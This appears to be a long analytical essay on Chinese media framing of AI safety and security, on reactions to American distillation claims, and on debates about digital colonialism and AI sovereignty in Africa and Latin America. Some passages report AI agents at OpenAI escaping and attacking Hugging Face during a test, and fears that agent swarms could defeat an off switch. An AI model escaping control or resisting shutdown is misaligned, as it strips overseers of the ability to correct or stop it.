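English-speaking researchers usually distinguish AI safety (preventing harm from the system itself) from security (protecting something against hostile people). Chinese uses *anquan* for both, as in food safety (*shipin anquan*) and national security (*guojia anquan*). Translators have to choose between the two words, and official translators do so inconsistently. According to Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 15 September that Beijing gives equal emphasis to development and "security". He also promised to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", and cited the new AI "Safety" Governance Framework 3.0. The standard Chinese versions of all three phrases use *anquan*. The People's Daily release likewise uses "secure, controllable" in one paragraph and "safety, reliability,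 controllability" soon after.

As a result, an English reader can mistake a text about state security for one about AI safety. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article in September whose title could be translated as "Build a comprehensive AI safety barrier". Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* (2026) ("China's state security minister raises six major AI risks"), from Singapore, lists the dangers he had in mind:

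- threats to political security, because hostile forces can use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and attack the political system and its ideology
- easier cyberattacks
- leaks of secrets, partly because Chinese users type sensitive information into foreign AI products
- monopoly, with an unnamed country using "national security" as a pretext for blacklists and export controls
- disruption of how the state governs society
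- changes in warfare

In almost all of these six risks, AI does what somebody wants, and the problem is whoever is directing it. None involves a machine that escapes human control, so an English headline about China's "AI safety" fears would badly mislead readers.

Someone who reads in translation that Zhang wants AI to be "secure" may make the opposite mistake, assuming that the article is about spies and censorship and missing its reference to loss of control. In other texts, *anquan* means both safety and security. People's Daily's *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026) (roughly, "Escort high-quality AI development with high-level *anquan*") opens by calling AI a key variable for national security, and quotes Xi on protecting both the people's interests and national security. No single English word covers both meanings, so it is safer to go by the harms a writer lists than by the translator's choice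 of word.

A foreign reader can miss much of the meaning of Xi's July speech. The headline of *Си Цзиньпин призвал удерживать ИИ под контролем* (2026) ("Xi Jinping called for keeping AI under control"), from Russia's RIA Novosti, suggests a warning about machines. In the quotation below it, Xi says that to keep AI under human control, countries must resist the "generalisation" of international and national security concepts. The term is as unclear in Russian as it is in English. An expert in People's Daily Online (2026) made what is almost certainly the same complaint more clearly, accusing Americans of "overstretching the concept of national security" to justify containing China. Xi's remark is therefore at least partly about trade and technology restrictions. Zhang quotes another passage from the speech, in which human control depends on laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency response.

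The complaint about overstretching also fits poorly with Chen's list, because the minister too uses a very broad concept of security, counting online rumours as a threat to the state.

### Official writers and their readers

People's Daily and Qiushi publish in Chinese mainly for officials and party members, and Xinhua, the state news agency, supplies text that other outlets reuse. Their commentators usually start from something Xi has said, so ten articles that call for "controllable" AI do not represent ten independent opinions. The writers differ in what they add to Xi's remarks. The Qiushi commentator illustrates the risks with biased algorithms, filter bubbles and misused data, while Zhang adds loss of control.

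China Daily, the English edition of Global Times and the broadcaster CGTN address foreigners, and spend more of their space on American conduct. The messages for foreign and Chinese audiences overlap somewhat, though. China Media Project (2026), a research group that studies the Chinese media, analysed the People's Daily front page of 17 August, where the editors had set two matching columns side by side like a traditional couplet. In the left-hand column, the newspaper promised Chinese readers that AI would develop in a beneficial, safe and fair way. In the right-hand one, it promised to share the technology with the Global South.

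David Bandurski, who directs the project, points out that the page presents AI's future as a promise from those in power. Americans, Britons and Germans are protesting against data centres, but he doesn't expect similar protests in China.

In a 2022 study, Jing Zeng, Chung-hong Chan and Mike Schäfer compared articles from public WeChat accounts with those in the official People's Daily. They found that WeChat writers were also mostly positive about AI and rarely debated it critically. The articles predate ChatGPT, so the study is now better evidence of how AI was discussed then than of how it is discussed today.

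*Negotiating AI(s) futures* (Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng, 2025) examines who shapes visions of AI in the United States, China and Germany. The researchers interviewed 40 people (18 in the United States, 12 in Germany and 10 in China) for 30 to 60 minutes each. They coded each interview for who promotes a vision, what kind of AI it concerns, how desirable it is and what it would lead to.

In China, the party-state sets the direction through policy and money, and companies follow eagerly. One interviewee who had studied in Britain recalled being told to stay abroad unless their business was about AI. In the United States, companies and the government promote a race for dominance. Companies also present AI as the key technology of the future, while academics, campaigners and journalists reply that it is only a tool. Germany has a wider range of views, with industry associations, unions, NGOs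 and researchers each promoting their own.

The Chinese interviewees expressed mixed views. They described AI as a trustworthy solution to social problems such as inequality and crime, but they also saw China as a "stumbling" superpower that depends on foreign chips. They criticised the technology industry as restless and focused on quick returns, and some said that ethics rules were largely cosmetic and that companies saw their ethics teams as obstacles. Several idealised European data protection law.

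Richter and colleagues identified nine visions, three in each country, and none centres on loss of control. The idea of a race and the fear of falling behind appear in all three countries. This makes the Chinese frame look less distinctive, since American companies also promise both speed and responsibility.

The Chinese part of the study has serious gaps. Journalists talked to the researchers informally but declined interviews, and the researchers found few civil society groups to approach. All ten interviewees came from companies or universities, so the finding that the state dominates comes from people outside the government. The interviewees' complaint that China had no equivalent of ChatGPT is also out of date, since the researchers submitted the paper in November 2024.

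### Replies to accusations of copying

American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, or training a model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would investigate, and in early September several US agencies issued an advisory alleging distillation on an "industrial scale".

The official press has mostly replied by questioning American motives. In Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), the trade researcher Zhou Mi attributed the allegations to American anxiety and a "hegemony mindset". A month earlier, People's Daily Online had called such accusations a new version of the "China threat" story. It cited the American journalist Taylor Lorenz, who reported that the lobby group Build American AI had paid for an influencer campaign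 that promoted American AI and attacked China's. If the report is right, some of the hostility was paid for, but that doesn't show whether anyone copied a model.

The commerce ministry gave a fuller answer, which Chen and Li (2026) reported in the Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless, said that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The first two points are in tension, because Chinese companies would not need the defence that everybody uses distillation if they had not copied American models. That defence is also incomplete, because the dispute is more about permission and scale than the technique itself.

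China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) answers American criticism of Chinese AI with a charge of hypocrisy. The editorial says that a new voluntary American framework exempts Chinese open models from government safety testing. This leaves American companies free to adapt and distil them while politicians call Chinese AI a threat. The charge is weak when applied to copying, since a company that publishes a model openly invites others to build on it. It is stronger against the claim that Chinese models are dangerous, because a government that believed this would presumably want to test them.

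The same editorial is unusually frank about China's weaknesses. It says Chinese chips take a long time and a lot of money to develop, good training data will become scarcer, and China should not mistake the success of one or two models for lasting strength. It is fairly calm about American chip controls, which it describes as extending to cloud computing. It calls them a serious challenge but says they are less effective against open models, because published algorithms spread more easily than hardware.

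### The September warnings

Global Times attacked Amodei's essay the day after he published it. *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) ("Aiming at China's AI! America's 'tech right' serves up a Cold War script") says that a call to slow down hides a plan to contain China. According to the article, Amodei would first strangle China's supply of technology to widen the American lead, and only then negotiate a joint slowdown from that position. It lists three measures: a ban on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, a crackdown on distillation, and protection against theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

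The China provisions that the Global Times criticises are in Amodei's plan. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, adds that Amodei asked Washington to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. But the Global Times writers leave out his other proposals that would restrict American companies, including the outside evaluators. Their objection to protecting model weights is also odd, since every developer of closed models wants to prevent theft.

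Global Times acknowledges that fast progress in AI has brought a real risk of losing control, which it calls a problem for all of humanity. It then argues against Amodei that shutting China out would raise the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", in the English wording carried by NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

This argument is partly convincing, because a slowdown that excludes one of the two leading countries could move the danger there, and few governments gladly negotiate restraint with someone who is trying to weaken them. But the editorial leaves out the possibility that chip controls could also reduce the danger, since fewer developers would be able to build the most powerful systems. Guo's statement two days later was milder. He said only that China had noted the American industry's remarks, and called for stronger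 safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control.

People's Daily discussed the subject without referring to the Americans. *用善治引领“智能向善”* (2026) ("Use good governance to guide AI towards good"), published the week Coxon resigned, is a dialogue between the paper's commentator Li Zheng and Zhu Minwu of Shanghai's Liberation Daily. Zhu says people should recognise AI's risks and guard against them before the "singularity" arrives, and should keep the right to decide whether and how far to use AI. Neither mentions Coxon. That may reflect caution, but the editors may also have planned the piece well before the resignation.

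Other Chinese outlets covered the resignation prominently. The Paper put the companies' nationality in its headline, *顶尖AI模型训练师离职，炮轰美国科技巨头* (2026) ("Top AI model trainer quits and blasts American tech giants"). Commercial sites went into more detail, and some of their coverage was as thoughtful as the best Western coverage.

虎嗅网's *Anthropic研究员辞职，警告AI竞赛正“拿全人类的命下注”* (2026) ("Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that the AI race is 'betting everyone's lives'") reprinted an article from the WeChat account Jingguan Ganzhi that traces a change in Anthropic's safety policy. In 2023 the company promised not to train models past certain danger thresholds without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced this with a promise to consider delay only if it was ahead of its rivals and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant. The writer treats extinction within ten years as a disputed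 personal judgement, and thinks July's attack on Hugging Face does not prove that a superintelligence would escape. The writer is more concerned that the laboratories see a danger and cannot find a way to stop.

爱范儿's *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026) ("Anthropic researcher's resignation floods the internet; seven AI experts warn in four days: could AI wipe out humanity?") discusses how decent people can keep building something they fear. It argues that individual conscience can speed up the AI race, because each company thinks falling behind less careful rivals would be morally dangerous. The writer also accepts some of the criticism of doom warnings, including the complaint that they distract from the harm fraud and automated decisions already do to people.

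This writer advises readers to separate behaviour that people have observed from what researchers infer and what they only imagine, and to ask what evidence would change the researchers' minds. Uncertainty should not be used to justify speeding up development. The practical questions are whether outside evaluators can see what they need, whether staff can report problems safely, and what level of danger would force a pause.

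*AI如“外星心智”降临地球！辞职帖获破亿浏览后Anthropic前研究员接受采访* ("AI as an 'alien mind' arriving on Earth: former Anthropic researcher interviewed after resignation post passes 100 million views"), by 许 on the financial site Wallstreetcn, retells Coxon's NBC interview at length, including Coxon's fear of AI that can hack, design biological weapons and control drones, and the argument that an off switch might fail once a swarm of agents has spread across the internet. It reports that Coxon supports Amodei's call for a slowdown, but leaves out the chip restrictions that angered Global Times.

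Chinese readers could therefore find a strong version of the extinction argument in their own language within days. But none of these three articles discusses whether China's laboratories face the same dilemma or what would make them pause. The writers may have avoided the question because it is politically risky, or they may have just kept to a story about American companies. Either way, a reader could conclude that only American companies develop AI recklessly.

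### Diplomatic cover or real concern

One interpretation is that China uses safety language as diplomatic cover, to look responsible, oppose American chip controls and recruit poorer countries to institutions it proposed, without slowing its own companies. The other is that officials and scientists are really worried.

The first interpretation explains a good deal. Global Times raises loss of control mainly as a reason not to exclude China. The People's Daily release for foreigners quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on precaution, yet celebrates Kimi K3, an open Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The China Daily editorial is more revealing because it treats the American decision not to test Chinese open models as a sign of those models' importance, when a writer mainly concerned with safety would probably have asked why nobody was testing them.

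Zhang wrote in Chinese for a domestic readership, which suggests that the language is not meant only for foreigners, and an article about audit logs and emergency drills is poor propaganda. The date adds a little support, since by December Trump had been calling AI takeover a hoax for months and China no longer needed to match American concern. But American denial also makes China look more responsible by comparison. Zhang was also expanding on Xi's speech, so the article may show loyalty more than worry.

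Scientists' remarks are better evidence of sincere concern, because they give technical reasons that go beyond slogans. In Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt*, Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the safety company Fangcun AI, says that finding and fixing flaws after release is becoming inadequate. New risks appear as models improve, and some models can already carry out attacks autonomously. Dong's company benefits from that message, and the headline presents trustworthiness as another area of competition. But this kind of self-interest can produce real safety work, since a model that customers don't trust is hard to sell. Together with Zeng Yi's call for a slowdown, such remarks make it hard to believe that Chinese researchers, at least, are inventing their concern.

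Officials' concern about AI may well be real, rather than a cover, but about a danger other than loss of control. Chen is probably entirely sincere about *anquan*, but the danger he has in mind is hostile people using AI against the party and the state. So a government can worry a great deal about AI and still spend little effort on systems that resist control.

Evidence about official priorities therefore has to concern loss of control specifically. Chinese companies already pay to comply with rules on political content, which shows only that the state cares about political content. It would be much stronger evidence if regulators delayed a Chinese model because testers had found that it evaded shutdown or copied itself. Framework 3.0 is weaker evidence because Guo described it as a set of recommendations. Open models offer a particularly good test because nobody can recall one after people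 have downloaded it. The case for real concern would be much stronger if the authorities required loss-of-control tests before such a release and published the results. Allowing the release of ever more capable models without these tests would make the talk of human control look less sincere.

Chinese outlets reported July's escape at OpenAI in detail, and the WeChat writer drew sensible lessons from it. Coverage of a similar accident in China would be a better test of the leadership's views, and the best one the press could provide. If agents from a Chinese laboratory escaped and People's Daily named the company and explained the failure, that would be strong evidence that the leadership regards loss of control as a practical problem. Silence would be harder to interpret, because officials might prefer to keep the story out of the papers whether they were frightened or indifferent.

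## Dependence and digital colonialism

China's party press promises to share AI with the Global South, and American cloud companies are investing in African data centres. Many African commentators distrust both. They complain of digital colonialism, in which foreign firms or states use technology to extract data, labour and income as colonial powers extracted resources. As a remedy, they usually propose AI sovereignty, a country's ability to build, run or govern the AI it depends on. JURIST's *AI Sovereignty in South Africa* (2026) argues that sovereignty also requires real influence over international decisions about AI, not just an invitation to the meetings.

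Columnists often combine four complaints:

- Foreign companies collect people's data, speech and culture and keep the profit.
- They pay low wages for labelling data and moderating content, work that can mean looking at violent material all day.
- Governments, banks and hospitals rely on foreign models and cloud services, whose owners can raise prices or cut off access.
- Poorer countries have little say in the rules.

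A government could resolve one of these concerns without resolving the others. A data protection law does not raise wages, and a national data centre can run models that badly paid workers helped to train.

### Where the idea comes from

The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane made the argument in a 2019 essay, *The Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, which circulated that July on a Kenyan technology-policy mailing list. The Kenyan publication The Elephant also carried it, as *Algorithmic Colonisation of Africa*. In the academic version, *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), Birhane says that governments led traditional colonialism and used brute force, whereas technology companies lead the new kind and gain power by controlling digital infrastructure.

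Birhane's main example is a project Facebook announced in 2016 to map population density across most of Africa using satellite images and computer vision. She argues that by making the map, Facebook appointed itself the authority on where Africans live. Facebook justified the project with talk of humanitarian aid and "connecting the unconnected", which she compares to colonizers' old claim that they were saving people who ought to be grateful.

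Birhane also argues that imported technology often doesn't fit. In rich countries, mammograms are a standard way to detect breast cancer early, but she cites a 2019 comparison that found they do not effectively reduce deaths in sub-Saharan Africa, where patients are younger, arrive with more advanced disease and have fewer treatments available. This is a good reason to test medical AI locally, but a weaker argument about ownership, because an African company selling the same unsuitable tool would have the same problem.

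A third claim is that imports stunt local industry. Birhane quotes an estimate that Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses, but this doesn't establish the claim, because Nigeria may import software because its own industry is small. She objects to the business model of the largest companies, not to AI or even Western AI, and she praises a model that a Kenyan researcher's team developed to detect disease in cassava plants.

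Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias proposed a broader theory, "data colonialism", in 2019. In a later summary, Couldry and Mejias (2022) agree with other critics that companies continuously extract economic value from human life through data, and add that this is a new stage in the centuries-old relationship between colonialism and capitalism. The theory covers anyone whose life produces data, including a commuter in Chicago. Columnists who use the term only for what the North does to the South have narrowed it. Under the original theory, a Nigerian company that harvested Nigerians' data would also be practising data colonialism.

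### How columnists use it now

The South African government gave these writers an embarrassing example in 2026, when it published a draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April and withdrew it on 26 April (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules*). Officials had drafted it with the help of AI, which invented some of the academic sources. *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), describes much of the draft's substance as sound, including a proposed fund to insure people against harm from AI.

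*The illusion of African AI sovereignty* (Moloto, 2026), a column in the Mail & Guardian, argues that the fake sources hide a bigger problem. It draws on Geci Karuri-Sebina of the Wits School of Governance in Johannesburg, who argues that African leaders are sleepwalking into technological subjugation. According to the column, foreign vendors supply 80 to 90% of Africa's cloud services.

The fake sources are poor evidence of dependence, because officials could have made the same mistake with a model built in Pretoria. The cloud figure is better evidence, though a large foreign share is dangerous mainly if customers cannot switch. Several competing foreign suppliers may leave a country freer than one domestic monopoly. But competition offers less protection if all the suppliers answer to the same foreign government, as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle do.

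Karuri-Sebina, Mlambo and colleagues wrote in another column that Africa must stop being "the world's digital quarry". The image is slightly misleading, because quarrying removes the stone, while people still have their data after a company copies it. But they may lose privacy, income or bargaining power.

*Africa lacks AI laws to protect culture and intellectual property*, an opinion piece from the University of Johannesburg, gives an example of lost income. According to the piece, AI image generators have replicated the Xhosa-inspired knitwear of the South African designer Laduma Ngxokolo. It also criticizes Korean instructors for teaching amapiano, a style of South African dance music, and factories in China for copying Ghanaian kente cloth, though neither practice requires AI. A domestic cloud would not help in any of these cases, but intellectual property law might.

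*AI: The Silent Storm Threatening South Africa's Future* (2026), a column in the South African newspaper The Independent on Saturday, says that outsourced labelling work in Kenya and South Africa exposes people to trauma "for pennies". The best-known evidence comes from Nairobi. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that workers there had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, to train its software to filter them out. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that former Facebook moderators could sue Meta in Kenya.

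The complaint about trauma depends on working conditions and medical care. Defenders of such work usually reply that it pays better than the local alternatives, which may be true but doesn't answer that complaint. AI sovereignty also does less to address it than any of the other complaints. A Kenyan laboratory that built its own model would need people to label the same material, and might pay them no better. The workers need enforceable labour law, and the 2024 ruling suggests that a country can apply it to a foreign company without owning any AI.

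Writers who complain of exclusion now have to explain why invitations to global talks are not enough. In July 2026 the United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. India's National Herald reported in *‘AI at runaway speed’* that Secretary-General António Guterres said every country had a seat at the table for the first time, but warned that computing capacity, data and talent remained concentrated in a few companies and countries. Inegbedion was more hopeful in *The fever in Geneva*, a column in Nigeria's Premium Times, and suggested that a shared commitment to cooperate might be worth more than another frontier model.

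*Will SA policy help or hinder in the AI race* (2026), a Business Day editorial, notes that South Africa is affiliated with two international AI bodies launched that month. The UN announced one, led jointly by Rwanda's president and the head of the American company Salesforce, and China led the creation of the other. Neither body can make a company in California change a model, so the complaint is now that South Africa can attend but still has little to bargain with.

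### Posts on X and stories in newsrooms

In a study published by the German broadcaster DW, Dhara Mungra examined posts on X from July to December 2025 in Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa, Ghana and Rwanda. Mungra found that African discussion of AI centres on capacity and control. The columnists likewise ask what African countries can build and who will govern it.

The study is weak evidence about Africans in general. People who post on X about AI are unlikely to be typical of their countries, and a few very active accounts can write many of the posts. English is an official language in all five countries, so the study leaves out French-speaking and Arab Africa. It also predates the warnings of autumn 2026. "Control" is ambiguous, since it can mean national ownership of a system or the ability to switch it off. People who rarely post about extinction have not necessarily considered and dismissed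 it.

Newsrooms may be giving the subject less attention than columnists are. DW Akademie's *AI in the media Kenya and South Africa* (2026) found that AI remains underexplored and often misunderstood in both countries' journalism. Some stories are too positive about development, while others dwell on the extractive nature of big technology firms or on disinformation. Reporters often said editors resisted their AI stories.

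### Minerals and markets as bargaining power

A July 2026 column in South Africa's Sunday World, "Turning the tables: Can South Africa lead demand side AI governance?", argues that a country with minerals and a large market can bargain with the companies that build AI. It draws on *The Essential Convergence* (2026), a report by the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group.

Most AI rules are "supply-side", meaning that they bind the developers. The report argues that these are not enough because they depend on the few states where developers are based, and because models spread beyond those states through downloads and online services. "Demand-side" rules apply where people use a system. An importing country can require risk assessments, certification or insurance before a developer may sell there.

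The report focuses more on extreme risks than on whether AI is shared fairly. ICT4Peace, a foundation that co-hosted the launch in Geneva with three other organisations, lists four such risks: AI-powered cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and irreversible loss of human control. The proposed Global Compact would set minimum safeguards against the worst of these and leave other AI law to each country.

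Commentators in different countries emphasised different parts of the report. In India, Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group unveils AI report* presented it as a call for the major powers to cooperate on dangerous AI. The Sunday World column focused on South Africa's bargaining power. At the launch, a panel that included South African and African Union experts discussed using minerals, procurement and market size to win fair deals and keep out dangerous models.

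Mbali Hlophe's *Africa must not only fuel the AI revolution it must shape it* (Daily Maverick, 2026) had already joined the two aims in March. Hlophe, an ANC member of Gauteng's provincial legislature, compares AI with the Natives Land Act of 1913, which forced Black South Africans off their land and into migrant labour. The mines made a few people rich, but almost none of the wealth reached the miners' communities. Hlophe sees the pattern returning in Congo, where miners, some of them children, dig cobalt by hand in tunnels that regularly collapse.

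Hlophe wants African governments to grant access to minerals and markets only in return for compliance with international AI safety standards, transparency, technology transfer and investment in African research. The digital colonialism argument is therefore compatible with fear of dangerous AI. Hlophe took the idea of urgent cooperation from a speech by Yoshua Bengio, who is best known in this debate for warning about loss of control.

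Minerals give a country power as a seller, though, which is different from the power its market gives it as a buyer. Hlophe overstates the power of minerals in saying that the AI supply chain would collapse without Africa's. Most cobalt goes into batteries, especially for cars and phones, and most platinum-group metals also go into other industries. An embargo aimed at AI laboratories would hurt carmakers first and cost the exporting country most of its mining income. Laboratories need so little of these metals that their suppliers could stockpile them or outbid other buyers.

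A dominant producer can still move a market. Congo suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 and later replaced the ban with quotas, and prices rose sharply. But a higher price is easier to win than a safety standard, because the buyer only has to pay. Global Solutions Initiative's *Equitable critical mineral value chains* lists further obstacles for producers, including foreign ownership, limited technological capabilities and trade barriers in export markets. Buyers are also organising. In February, representatives of 54 countries attended an American meeting on securing mineral supplies, and Eco-Business' *What does the US pursuit of critical minerals mean* says gains are uncertain for producers that want to process more of their own ore.

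South Africa has a better claim to leverage than most countries. Adams (2026) writes in *South Africa Has AI Leverage. Its Draft Policy Leaves It Unused* that the country has about 88% of the world's reserves of platinum-group metals and the continent's largest data centre market. Microsoft plans to spend another 5.4 billion rand (about $300 million) there by the end of 2027. Huawei already runs three data centres in the country and bundles the Chinese model DeepSeek with its cloud services, reportedly at a discount of more than 90% in some cases.

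Writing in an American outlet, Adams treats both offers as forms of dependence and complains that the draft policy did not specify what South Africa wanted in return for access. The government withdrew the draft three days later because of the invented sources, so it has a second chance to state its demands.

### Bargaining without a common policy

A small country has little bargaining power over an AI developer on its own. Suppose a developer earns $15 million a year in each of five countries, and passing one set of safety tests costs $50 million a year. If only one country requires the tests, the developer leaves that country. If all five require the same tests, it would lose $75 million a year by leaving, so it complies. If two drop the requirement, the developer leaves the other three, which are worth only $45 million. It also leaves if each country requires different tests, because it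 would have to spend $50 million to keep each $15 million market.

Every government also has a reason to let others press developers for safer models, since a safer model benefits users everywhere. The European Union reduces this problem by having one market and one AI law, both of which the countries in the Strategic Foresight Group's report lack.

Their policies also differ. GIGA, a German research institute, groups the United Arab Emirates with the United States and China as countries that favour light regulation, and South Korea with those that prefer comprehensive rules. It places India and Brazil in between. A typology from Fudan University in Shanghai divides the Global South into four groups. It describes most African Union members as putting development first, and India, Brazil, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia as pursuing autonomy in technology and regulation. A government that mainly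 wants cheap AI soon will be reluctant to insist on tests first.

When the United States shut South Africa out of this year's G20, middle powers "said little and did nothing", according to Tech Policy Press' *From Davos to New Delhi rupture of global order tests AI governance*. Governments that did not defend South Africa's place at a meeting will probably not pay more for AI to support it.

The report's defenders can answer that buyers need to agree only on the worst dangers. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) says that countries as different as the United States, China, India and Brazil are adopting complementary safeguards, such as evaluation before release and incident reporting. As evidence, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, says that Brazil and South Korea have passed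 laws, but the report's own summary describes both countries as still developing them. Even where a law exists, one certificate can satisfy both a country and its neighbour only if their tests are similar enough.

Shared certificates may be the most practical version of the plan. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that the great powers cannot credibly verify each other's AI, which gives technically capable middle powers a chance to certify systems and mediate between rival sets of rules. Most African governments currently lack the evaluators to certify systems themselves, but they could agree to accept only models certified by an institute in, say, Seoul or Singapore, which would require little of them. They would then depend on a foreign evaluator, though one with less at stake than the seller.

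The American-Chinese rivalry lets buyers such as South Africa play Microsoft off against Huawei to get a better price. But if South Africa demands costly safety tests, either company can offer a neighboring country a deal without them.

Even a united group of buyers would miss some of the danger. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during a test, before there was any product for an importing country to refuse. Buyers could prevent such accidents only if they made market access depend on how a company tests its models, as well as on what it sells. The group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, suggests a threshold for high-risk models somewhere between 10^26 and 10^27 computing operations. But a dangerous model could fall below a fixed threshold, because developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing.

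David Tudor, who works for the South African technology group Naspers and its subsidiary Prosus, thinks these debates overrate formal agreements. In *SA can do much more than merely take a seat*, Tudor (2026) points out that India convened a summit without waiting for permission and that 92 countries and organisations endorsed its declaration. Because the declaration is voluntary, Tudor expects countries with capable regulators to gain most from it. Tudor also wants companies to take part when governments write the rules, which would benefit Naspers. But the point about regulators also applies to the bargaining plan, because a country cannot enforce a condition that its government cannot check.

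### Sovereignty in Latin America

In Latin America the question is often about income. The Crónica columnist's worry about who will own the gains from AI is a new version of an old concern in the region. Starting in the 1950s and 1960s, Latin American economists and sociologists developed dependency theory, which holds that countries exporting raw materials and importing manufactured goods stay subordinate even when they govern themselves. A Brazilian who sends data abroad and then pays to use the model trained on it is in a similar position.

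*Bridging the AI Divide*, from ORF America, the American affiliate of an Indian think tank, proposes a joint response through BRICS, the group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Members would finance a shared computing hub, partly through the group's New Development Bank, and build models suited to their own languages and economies. The proposal emphasises cooperation among Brazil, India, South Africa and newer members such as Egypt and Ethiopia, but does not list China, the member with the most AI to sell. The hub would probably have to buy from China or the United States to get enough chips.

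Waslekar also wants Global South countries to explore independent models, as he told Fudan University (2026) in March. This would reduce dependence, but it conflicts with his own report if those models approach the frontier, because more developers could then cause the extreme risks that the Compact is meant to prevent. Smaller models for health care or regional languages avoid most of this conflict.

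### Conquest, cheap models and cameras

The most common objection to the comparison with colonialism is that there has been no conquest. People in Johannesburg choose to use ChatGPT and can stop, whereas South Africa's Land Act removed people from their homes. Birhane accepts this difference and includes it in her definition. Couldry and Mejias reply that the essential feature of colonialism is the taking of resources, and that violence was a means of doing so. Dependency theorists perhaps offer a better reply, because they were writing about countries that had been independent for well over a century.

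These replies justify comparing who owns what, but not comparing the suffering. A columnist who compares a cloud contract to a land seizure risks making the seizure seem less serious. Congo's cobalt tunnels are an exception because the danger there is physical.

A second objection is that foreign AI is often the cheapest AI a poor country can get. A clinic that pays a tenth of the usual price for a model can spend the savings on nurses. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the age of AI* argues that no state can dominate every part of AI, and that sovereignty must not become an excuse for avoiding the best systems. The institute has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, which sells cloud services, but the argument's validity does not depend on who funds the institute.

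Critics of dependence mostly agree that isolation would be a mistake. In The Media Online's *Why Africa’s AI moment is a strategic lever* (2026), Selamawit Engida Abdella of the Global Center on AI Governance says that sovereignty is "not about isolation" but about keeping meaningful control over data and models. Abdella wrote the report under discussion with one colleague and a specialist from SAS, which sells AI. A better argument against dependence is that a low price today may rise once switching becomes expensive. This concern is strong for a cloud service holding ten years of hospital records, but much weaker for an open model, which a country can download and keep running whatever its maker does later. A government could therefore accept a cheap open model and still avoid a long cloud contract.

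The third objection is harder to answer because it concerns African governments themselves. At least 11 of them have spent more than $2 billion on Chinese-built surveillance systems with facial recognition, according to *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent* by CIPESA, an African digital-rights organisation. The governments say the cameras help fight crime, but CIPESA finds no independent evidence that they work and says authorities use them to track protesters and silence dissent.

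Birhane raised the use of facial recognition in Harare, Kampala and Johannesburg, and warned that Kenya's biometric identity scheme could exclude minorities who struggle to obtain the documents it requires. These systems can be seen as another form of dependence because the equipment is foreign. But governments chose to buy them, and using a domestic supplier would not make the surveillance less harsh. Moving the servers from Shenzhen to Nairobi would give the Kenyan state, but not protesters, more control over the data. Courts and data protection laws can in principle restrain both foreign companies and local police, provided that the police obey them.

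## Falling behind as the main danger

Some writers worry more that poor countries will get AI too late than that they will get it on bad terms, which is what critics of digital colonialism fear. Those worried about delay blame slow adoption on caution and weak infrastructure, and they want AI put to work quickly and regulated lightly.

The clearest recent statement of this view comes from Washington. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, wrote the foreword to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, published in August. Gill says AI has thrown developing economies a lifeline, and that they should leave the rich world to "agonize over whether AI will one day doom humanity". The argument has three premises:

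- **Growth.** Poor countries need AI to grow quickly.
- **Lasting loss.** Countries that adopt it late do not catch up.
- **Regulation.** Heavy rules slow adoption and cost more than the harm they prevent.

Gill concedes that AI could destroy call-centre jobs, deepen dependence on foreign technology and help governments repress people, but says these dangers strengthen the case for acting immediately. They are a reason to prepare, but it is less clear that a country about to lose its call-centre jobs should respond by buying AI faster.

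### Growth that depends on AI

The World Bank argues that poor countries have less to lose from AI than rich ones and almost as much to gain. According to its press release, *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in developing countries at risk of automation, against 14.2% in high-income countries. It could make workers noticeably more productive in 16.2% of jobs in developing countries, against 18.7% in high-income ones. Gill's foreword gives higher figures for automation, under a tenth of jobs in developing countries and over a third in high-income ones, perhaps because it also counts other kinds of AI, but the ratio is similar.

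Some projects have had impressive results. In Ghana, a mathematics tutor that works by text message produced nearly a year's worth of learning for as little as $5 a student. AI weather forecasts saved small farmers in the Indian state of Telangana up to $560 each. In Bangladesh, AI imaging raised the number of patients screened each day for diabetic eye problems by 40%, though that figure doesn't measure how many keep their sight.

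Such evidence is rare. According to the World Bank, only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. More than half of the government agencies the Bank surveyed have no way to evaluate how well their AI performs. A tool can also fail in a new setting. For example, a medical AI trained on data from wealthy countries recommended more laboratory tests in Nigeria than local conditions justified.

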